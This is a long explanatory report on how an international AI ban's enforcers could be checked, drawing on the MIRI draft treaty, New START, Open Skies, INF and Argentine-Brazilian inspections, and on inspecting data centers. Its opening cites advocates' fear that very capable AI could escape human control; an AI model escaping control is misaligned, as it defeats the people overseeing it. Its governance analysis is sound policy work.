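# Mutual Inspection and Shared Hardware Control as Checks on the Enforcers of an AI Ban

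## Why the enforcers of an AI ban would need checks

An AI ban is an international agreement that forbids developing artificial intelligence beyond some limit, for a long time or indefinitely. No such agreement is in force. Advocates of a ban fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control, and they want it to be international because a country or company that stopped alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. The enforcers would be the states or international bodies with the power to inspect others, punish them or switch off their AI hardware.

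A state that can inspect other countries' data centers and shut down their chips might exempt itself, go easy on its allies, or build the AI it forbids everyone else to build. Proposals for constraining the enforcers rely partly on inspection, which arms control has used for decades, and partly on the design of the chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, published a full draft of a ban in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles of treaty text, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they want the ban to last until researchers can build such systems safely, which could take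 decades. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, but the draft is a useful example because it specifies who would hold which power.

### What a ban would control

Companies train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips, which adjust the model's billions or trillions of internal numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model is called inference. The calculation that either task requires is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

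Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit compute instead, because a developer can estimate it and an inspector can check it before the run begins. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Models that predate the agreement can receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. These limits are tight compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the prohibited line.

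Training on that scale takes thousands of expensive chips, so the draft controls the hardware too. It measures computing power against the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be housed at a declared site, a facility that a party has listed and opened to inspection. The limit is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at a realistic load. At that speed, they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Someone with a cluster just small enough to avoid declaration could therefore do a modest training run unnoticed, but would need years to do a forbidden one.

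Controlling a ban's restricted compute, meaning the chips and data centers it covers, looks feasible mainly because so few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the process requires. China has a smaller domestic supply chain. This concentration makes chips easy to track, but it also gives the few governments with authority over these firms power over everyone else.

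Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or allows them to be trained with less compute.

All of this depends on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the rules. Amodo, an engineering firm, builds verification tools and so has an interest in demand for them. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims a party might need to prove, such as that a set of chips is running only inference and no training. The hard part is proving this to a rival without handing over the model or its users' data.

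### What the enforcers could do

Under the MIRI draft, the states that join form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council initially has two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints the head of the technical body. The technical body does the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and proposing changes to the limits. Both council members must agree to council decisions, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. In urgent cases the head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

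The enforcers would have considerable power over other states. Every party must register the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters within 120 days, and must get approval before moving any of them. No training run above 10²² FLOP may begin until an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, have approved it in writing. The permitted monitoring methods include remote deactivation, which would let the council disable chips whose compliance it cannot verify. If a state or company appears to be building superintelligence anyway, any party may, as a last resort, sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the hardware or destroy it by military force.

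A country that ran permitted AI services on its chips would thus depend on the continuing consent of two foreign governments, which would know where all its large clusters were. The ban would also raise the reward for cheating. Without a ban, a developer that pulls ahead has rivals close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a working ban, an enforcer that secretly kept developing AI would extend its lead for as long as the others obeyed.

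Most of the duties in the draft bind the leading states too. The ban on superintelligence, the FLOP limits, the registration of clusters and the continuous on-site checks apply to "each Party", including the United States and China. Under the approval rule, a Chinese inspector could stop a training run in Texas and an American inspector could stop one in Hangzhou. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, give up its large clusters or make them inoperable.

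The agreement's procedures treat the parties less equally than its duties do. The two council members can amend the agreement by consensus between themselves, while other parties may only recommend changes. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, a right no other party has.

### How an enforcer could escape the ban

The most open way for an enforcer to escape the ban is a legal exemption, and armed forces are the most likely to get one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in *d/acc* (2025) that any safety regulation a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He thought this was a serious gap because he considered militaries the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence led to disaster. He was writing about national regulation and gave no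 examples, but one is the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

The MIRI draft contains a milder version of the same thing. Sites that matter to national security may get more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The reason is legitimate, since intelligence agencies and militaries run large computers for purposes unrelated to AI and will not give a rival free access to them. Scher and colleagues insist that somebody must still verify that such sites do no forbidden training, and they acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if states saw it as unfair. A separate clause lets the technical body permit training above the 10²⁴ limit for uses that its head considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless a council member objects,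 so two members that wanted the same exception could have it.

Selective enforcement needs no exemption in the rules, because the enforcer can apply them to some states and overlook violations by others. The weak point in the MIRI draft is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. It requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil or an ally's. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The council in the MIRI draft also reviews each use of force after the fact, but on a plain reading of the voting rule, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's own vote.

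The design benefits from the rivalry between the two council members, who have strong reasons to watch each other and would each run their own intelligence effort alongside the technical body. But that rivalry protects them from each other far better than it protects a third country. A state outside the council has no vote when the two agree to order it to surrender hardware, and it cannot force an inspection when they agree not to inspect each other.

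An enforcer could also follow the rules in public while secretly misusing its powers or data. It could use a register of every large cluster, created for verification, to choose targets for sabotage. It could also threaten remote deactivation in a trade dispute. The files for a monitored training run would include code and data useful to a competitor. Inspections have been misused in this way before. The United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s lost much of its credibility when it emerged that United States intelligence had used its work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

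Secret research might bring a cheating enforcer the largest gain. If efficiency kept tripling each year inside one hidden program while the rest of the world made no progress, the program's compute would be 27 times as effective after three years. A training run at the prohibited line of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a program would need few chips and perhaps only a small team, and a military site with limited access for foreigners would suit it well.

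Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would put unrivaled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This supports a ban over a race, but it leaves open how much safer a ban would be if its enforcers were under the same control as everyone else. On that question they offer only a short list of possible safeguards, including narrow authority and controls shared among several states.

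### The nuclear precedent for unequal duties

The best-known agreement with openly unequal duties is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. These safeguards include accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, and cover all the nuclear material in those countries' peaceful programs.

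The treaty does not oblige the five to accept safeguards. Each has accepted them under a voluntary agreement that lets it choose which civilian facilities to open and exclude its weapons sites. The agency inspects only a handful of the facilities offered. The United States announced its offer in 1967, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, whose industries feared that inspection would burden them but not their American competitors. In exchange for the unequal terms, the other parties received a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Many of the other parties regard the disarmament commitment as unfulfilled.

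The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, has lasted more than half a century. As Scher and colleagues note, it is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. It would still be a risky model for AI. The treaty preserved an existing inequality, whereas exempting the enforcers of an AI ban would create one, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Nuclear states also deter one another, but advocates of an AI ban think that a single superintelligence could be fatal to everybody, even if an enforcer controlled it.

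### Where politics stands in late 2026

Governments are discussing AI risk but have agreed to nothing like a ban, and the developers' own staff have gone further than most politicians. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. They signed as individuals and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported the reasoning behind the statement: no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that all of them are slowing under the same rules.

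On September 12 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the main objection, from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official. He argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and that if the companies did not act on their words, the campaign would prove to be a bid to capture their regulators. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly attributed the executives' appeals to a wish to preserve their market dominance. An American enforcer of a ban would face this distrust from the start, whatever its intentions.

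That month, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). (The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI".) Neither step limits what either country may build. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions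 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Three kinds of check

Under mutual inspection, every party inspects the others and is inspected under the same rules. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces this way under the New START treaty, and a wider group of states inspected one another from the air under the Open Skies treaty. With shared keys, restricted chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their permission, each with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If hardware rules applied to all parties' chips alike, an enforcer could not single anyone out. In a scheme that Buterin sketched, the signatures that keep one large AI machine running keep all of them running, so an enforcer could not switch off a rival's chips and spare its own.

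The MIRI draft relies mostly on inspection. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and chips that need approval from several parties, but only in their notes, as options negotiators could add if they worried about a party withdrawing.

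## How New START and Open Skies made inspection mutual

Nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rival states inspecting each other on equal terms. Between 2011 and 2020, American inspectors regularly visited Russian missile bases and counted warheads under New START, and Russian inspectors did the same in the United States. In roughly the same years, more than thirty countries photographed one another's territory from the air under the Open Skies treaty. Both treaties set annual quotas for the visits or flights each party could make and had to accept. Neither treaty now binds the United States and Russia.

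### What New START limited

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, covering intercontinental missiles on land, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. The two presidents signed it in April 2010, and it took effect on February 5, 2011. According to the US Department of Defense, each side had seven years to meet three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's missile tube, counted as deployed only while it held a missile. The limit of 800 made it harder to exceed the other limits quickly, because without it a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them from storage.

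The first START treaty, from 1991, estimated warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile, and the estimates could be far off. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the last count under those rules, in July 2009, showed more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither country kept its bombers loaded.

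The limits were identical, but they required deeper cuts from the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported that, in the first declarations, the United States was above all three limits and Russia above only one. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

| | Limit | US, Feb. 2011 | Russia, Feb. 2011 | US, Feb. 2018 | Russia, Feb. 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
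| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 652 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 779 |

Every six months, each side also had to give the other a complete database of what weapons it owned and where it kept them. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and its owner had to send a notification when it moved to another site, changed status or reached the end of its life. By February 2023 the two governments had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or nearly six a day. With these records, each side could follow a missile from the factory to its silo to the scrapyard, and a missile without a record would have been evidence of cheating.

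The treaty also provided for an exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year. Each country chose which of its own launches to include. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, with a delegation from each side, was to meet at least twice a year to discuss disputes and adjust procedures. It could settle a question only if both delegations agreed.

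### One inspection, from notice to report

New START let the United States and Russia each make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, covered places such as storage depots and repair plants, and sites that the inspected country said it no longer used for these weapons.

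To inspect a Russian missile base, the United States notified Russia at least 32 hours before its team landed, through a communications center that each government runs for such messages. The notice gave the arrival time but not the base. Up to ten inspectors, all from a list Russia had already reviewed, flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. The team leader told the Russian escorts which base to open only after landing. The base then had about an hour to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to hide one.

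When the team reached the base, Russian officers stated how many missiles it held and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors chose one missile. The Russians opened its front end, with each warhead covered to hide its design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the Russians said an object was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Under *New START Annex Inspections*, the inspectors could also read the identifier on the chosen missile and on every spare missile at the base, from a spot that an escort picked. At the end, the team leader and an escort signed a written report, and either government could take an unresolved question to the commission.

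Inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile, but staff at the base had to state their figures before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false figure could be exposed. Suppose a base had 50 missiles and five of them carried more warheads than Russia had stated. One random choice would expose the cheating one time in ten, and ten such visits would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) accordingly describes the purpose of these visits as deterrence.

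New START had two large gaps. Inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared at some point, so each side relied on satellites to find hidden ones and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty also put no limit on warheads in storage.

### Nine working years and a long breakdown

At first both governments used their full inspection quotas. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records 18 inspections by each side in 2011, the maximum. Rose Gottemoeller, then the department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all before stopping in March 2020. Full quotas on both sides for nine years would come to 324, so neither side can have skipped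 many.

Inspections stopped by mutual agreement because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and when the United States tried to restart inspections that summer, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. In a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Russian foreign ministry accused Washington of seeking inspections on terms that were "creating unilateral advantages for the United States." Russia complained that sanctions on visas and flights kept its inspectors at home, and the state news agency TASS still gives this as a reason for what followed. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

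On January 31, 2023, the State Department declared Russia in violation of New START. It could no longer verify exactly how many warheads Russia had deployed. Still, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it judged that the number was probably below the treaty's limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year had been too small to matter militarily. An AI ban could not tolerate that much uncertainty, because one hidden project could matter far more than a few dozen extra warheads between countries that own thousands.

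Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before treaty activities could resume. He also complained that the treaty ignored the nuclear weapons of Britain and France, which were never parties to it.

The United States retaliated in kind, withholding from Russia what Russia had withheld from it. It stopped its twice-yearly data exchange in March 2023. On June 1 it stopped sharing telemetry and routine notifications of where its weapons were, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department (2023) described these countermeasures as proportionate and reversible. Both countries kept warning each other of ballistic missile launches and major exercises, because separate agreements from the 1980s covered those warnings and a launch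 without notice could look like an attack.

This made the two sides equal again, but only in that neither received data from the other. Russia did not reverse its decision. Retaliation in kind works when a violator wants back what it has lost, and by 2023 Putin cared more about the war in Ukraine than about visits to American bases. Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to the numerical limits. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) notes Russia's repeated statements of this in the same passage as its violations. The promises outlasted the inspections, which suggests that each side stayed near the limits mainly because it did not want an arms race and knew the other could add warheads to existing missiles.

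New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides observe its limits for another year. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, says Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported no change in late September.

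Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Their statement doesn't limit weapons or give anyone a right to inspect. For the first time in decades, no treaty restricts the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia.

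### How Open Skies worked

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but Moscow rejected the idea as spying. NATO members and former members of the Soviet bloc signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki in March 1992. It entered into force in January 2002 and eventually had 34 parties. Each party may fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over any point in another party's territory.

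The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) requires each party to accept a yearly quota of flights based roughly on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Germany, France, Britain and several others, and 2 for Portugal. No party may make more flights in total than it must accept, and any two parties have the right to fly over each other equally often. No country may use more than half of another's quota, which protects small states from constant monitoring by one neighbor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which must accept four flights, so no single country can make more than two of them.

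In practice the parties divided the flights each year by negotiation, and the result was more equal between groups of states than between pairs. The first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which received four over the United States and 22 over Canada and European members of NATO. In total, other countries could make 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, which could make 26 over other countries.

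For each Open Skies flight, the observing country gives every party to the treaty at least 72 hours' notice. After arriving, its team submits a mission plan showing the route. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for reasons such as bad weather, but its changes cannot put any of its territory off limits. The flight can start 24 hours after the team submits the plan and must end within 96 hours of the team's arrival. The host may insist that the team use one of the host's aircraft, which must then carry sensors of the agreed quality. If the team brings its own aircraft, the host may send along two monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each station where the crew operates a sensor.

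These deadlines favor the host. The US Congressional Research Service (2016) observed that 72 hours is enough time to suspend a sensitive military exercise. But it is too little time to hide an airfield or a tank division, and in 1992 European governments mainly wanted to watch large conventional forces.

Open Skies deliberately limits the sensors on its flights. Photographs and video may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, so objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimeters for infrared and three meters for radar. Any sensor must be commercially available to all parties, so a country with better spy technology cannot use it on these flights. On the way to and from the host's territory, the sensors stay behind covers that crews can remove only from outside the aircraft. The aircraft may not record radio or other electronic signals.

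The observer and the host both watch the crew seal the film, and each receives a full set of images. Any other treaty party may request copies. The observer must send all parties a report within seven days.

### Data for two, or data for everyone

The main difference between Open Skies and New START is the right to request copies of images. Under New START, only the American and Russian governments saw the detailed database and the inspectors' reports. Other countries, which would also suffer in a nuclear war, had to rely on published totals and whatever the two governments chose to tell them. Under Open Skies, a country with no satellites could obtain the same images the United States or Russia had taken and draw its own conclusions. It could also borrow another country's aircraft or join a shared flight. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, observers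 from the United States, Canada and four European countries flew over Ukraine together to show support.

Sharing results so widely probably limited what the Open Skies parties were willing to show. Russia let the United States count the warheads on a missile under New START, whose rules were written for those two countries alone. It is hard to imagine either country doing the same for more than thirty governments, and the images that the Open Skies parties agreed to share were about as detailed as a good commercial satellite image. The parties to an AI ban would face the same choice between sharing widely and showing more detail with the code and data of training runs.

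The parties had flown more than 1,500 missions by 2020. The United States flew over Russia roughly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. The parties again retaliated in kind when disputes arose over the flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. The United States responded by shortening the flights it allowed over Hawaii and ending overnight stops for Russian crews at two air bases.

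Georgia, a small state, also retaliated against Russia. The Open Skies Treaty keeps flights at least ten kilometers from the border of any state that is not a party. Russia applied this rule along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia, unlike nearly all other countries, recognizes as independent. Georgia then refused to accept Russian flights over its territory. The treaty's commission decides by consensus, so the dispute eventually blocked agreement on the 2018 flight quotas. Routine flights stopped for all parties that year, but Russia did not change its position.

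### The two largest parties leave

President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave Open Skies, and the withdrawal took effect in November. The administration objected to the limit on Kaliningrad flights and accused Russia of using the images to plan attacks on American infrastructure. The Moscow Times (2020) quotes the accusation that Russia had "weaponized the treaty by making it into a tool of intimidation and threat." The treaty allows parties to use the images only for its own purposes, but nobody can check how an air force uses the images it keeps.

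The United States lost little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty. Its own satellites take sharper pictures than the treaty allows, so the flights had mostly benefited its allies, many of whom asked it to stay.

After the United States left Open Skies, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the images on. Russia asked the remaining parties for written guarantees that they would not share the images with Washington and would let it continue to photograph American bases in Europe. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and it left in December 2021. The other parties have kept the treaty in force without the two countries whose forces it was mainly designed to watch. The rule that gave small states access to the images also meant that the strongest party could leave and, at least in Russia's view, keep the benefits.

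### Inspectors at the factory gate

New START inspectors came for a day or two at a time, but inspectors under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lived next to the factory they were watching. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, while each other's inspectors watched.

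The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike. Satellite images could show a long sealed canister leaving the factory by rail, but not which missile was inside.

The two governments agreed on continuous monitoring at the gate. Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived at Votkinsk and monitored the gate around the clock for 13 years. They had no right to enter the factory, but they checked the size of departing trucks and rail cars and examined any large enough to carry a banned missile. From 1990 they could also pass missile canisters through an X-ray scanner, and a few times a year they could have one opened. The scanner caused a serious dispute in March 1990, when the Soviet side sent several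 missiles out of the factory without a scan before the governments had settled how it would operate.

Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They had much less to find, because there was no similar risk at Magna of confusing a banned missile with a permitted one. The United States accepted foreign inspectors at Magna mainly because it could not otherwise have put its own at Votkinsk.

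The ban on these missiles had no end date, but the inspections ended after 13 years, in 2001. After that, each side could monitor the other only with satellites and other intelligence. The United States eventually concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. With no right to inspect, neither government could settle the question to the other's satisfaction. An AI ban meant to last for decades would need inspections that last as long as the ban.

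### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. In the 1970s and 1980s, both were developing ways to enrich uranium, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about the other's intentions. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began inviting each other to visit enrichment plants that had been secret.

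In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's nuclear authorities lend the agency inspectors, whom it sends to the other country's sites. They compare a facility's records with the uranium and plutonium on site, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that previous teams left. The governing commission has two members from each country, and the post of secretary alternates between the two nationalities.

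Two neighbors that inspect each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency makes its own inspections in both countries and draws its own conclusions, so other governments do not have to rely only on the two countries' word about each other.

The inspections have also had to protect industrial secrets. When Brazil built an enrichment plant at Resende in the early 2000s, it put panels around its centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium, and refused to let the international agency's inspectors see them in full. The two sides compromised by letting inspectors see the pipes and connections around the machines and measure the uranium going in and out, which was enough to establish that none was missing. Inspections of data centers would need a similar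 compromise.

### Why the strongest states accepted inspection

The United States and Russia accepted New START inspections because each learned things it could not find out alone. A satellite can count silos, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States left Open Skies, which offered it almost no such information. An AI ban looks more like New START in this respect. Satellite images can show a large data center, and analysts can estimate its electricity use from the cooling equipment, but the images cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Washington and Beijing would each need access to the other's sites to find out, and offering access to their own would be the obvious way to get it.

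The inspections also depended on the two countries having roughly equal forces, which made identical quotas a fair exchange. Either side could cancel the other's advantage by building more. The other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could never make such a bargain with its five nuclear powers, because they have no weapons to open to inspection in return. Countries without large AI data centers would have the same difficulty under an AI ban, so the agreement itself would have to give their inspectors the right to enter American and Chinese sites.

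New START gave no court or outside body authority over the United States and Russia. The State Department called Russia's suspension "legally invalid", but only the treaty's consultative commission could discuss it, and Russia had stopped attending. The two vetoes in the MIRI draft's Executive Council create the same weakness.

The United States and Russia had also been inspecting each other's missile sites since 1988, and when New START took effect in 2011, it simplified procedures that both militaries already knew. The United States and China have no such history. China has accepted international inspectors at its declared chemical weapons sites and at some civilian nuclear facilities, but it has never agreed to let American inspectors count its missiles, and it has declined American invitations to join nuclear arms control talks with Russia.

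## Mutual inspection of data centers

If the United States and China enforced an AI ban together, Chinese inspectors would work in American data centers and American inspectors in Chinese ones. They could borrow much of their routine from New START, under which the host declared its items, every item had an identifier, and the visitors chose at random what to inspect. New START inspectors only had to establish what a country owned, but data center inspectors would also have to establish what the machines were doing.

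### Why chips are harder to inspect than missiles

A banned missile is illegal wherever it is, but an H100 chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night with no visible change. Inspectors would also have to show that none of thousands of chips had worked on a forbidden model between visits. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for particles long after uranium work has ended, but a training run leaves no such trace once the owner has moved the finished model elsewhere and wiped the chips' memory.

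The host also risks more by admitting inspectors to a data center than it does in a warhead inspection. Russian inspectors learned almost nothing about how to build a warhead by counting covered ones, but anyone who copies a model's weights (its internal numbers) has the model. The weights of a leading model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, which can fit on a portable drive. The same building may hold customers' private data or run software for an intelligence agency.

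*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which whatever a state reveals to show that it is obeying an agreement may make it less secure. The report calls this the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. The tradeoff would be especially awkward with enforcers. A cheating state could give the same reasons as an honest one for refusing access, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

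*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a comparison with arms control, concludes that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation would be considerable, however. Governments would need a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what is on them. They would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

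### Counting the chips and watching the doors

Visiting inspectors would compare the chips in a site's racks with its declared list of serial numbers, and they could check a random sample instead of every chip. If one percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Finding every chip in the sample would therefore be strong evidence that nobody had taken many declared chips to a secret site.

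Mutual inspection cannot reveal chips that a state never declared. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Inspectors could keep the number of untraced chips from growing by counting new chips as they leave the few factories that can make them. For chips already sold, a ban would depend on honest first declarations and on intelligence services to check them.

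Between visits, inspectors would rely on seals on the racks and cameras at the doors. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Other sensors would check for radio or sound signals that could carry data out of the building. To protect the host, these sensors would send the inspectors only an alarm.

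Seals and cameras can show that nobody has removed a chip or added a cable, but they can't show what the chips are computing. An operator can start a computation from another city. A determined government might also defeat the seals and cameras, so inspectors would have to take away some of the equipment at random and examine it.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip draws more electricity when it works harder, so inspectors could compare a site's power use with the work its owner declared. A supposedly idle cluster drawing full power would be grounds for suspicion. Finer measurements may also distinguish kinds of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some runs hid training inside declared inference. Power readings cannot distinguish training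 a permitted model from training a forbidden one, and an operator could run pointless calculations to disguise a pattern.

Network traffic distinguishes training from inference more clearly. In a large training run, many groups of chips each work on a different part of the data, and after every step they must exchange adjustments to the weights. In inference, each group can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. If a training step took ten seconds, each group would send and receive about 260 gigabytes per second. To serve users, a rack of 72 chips needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second.

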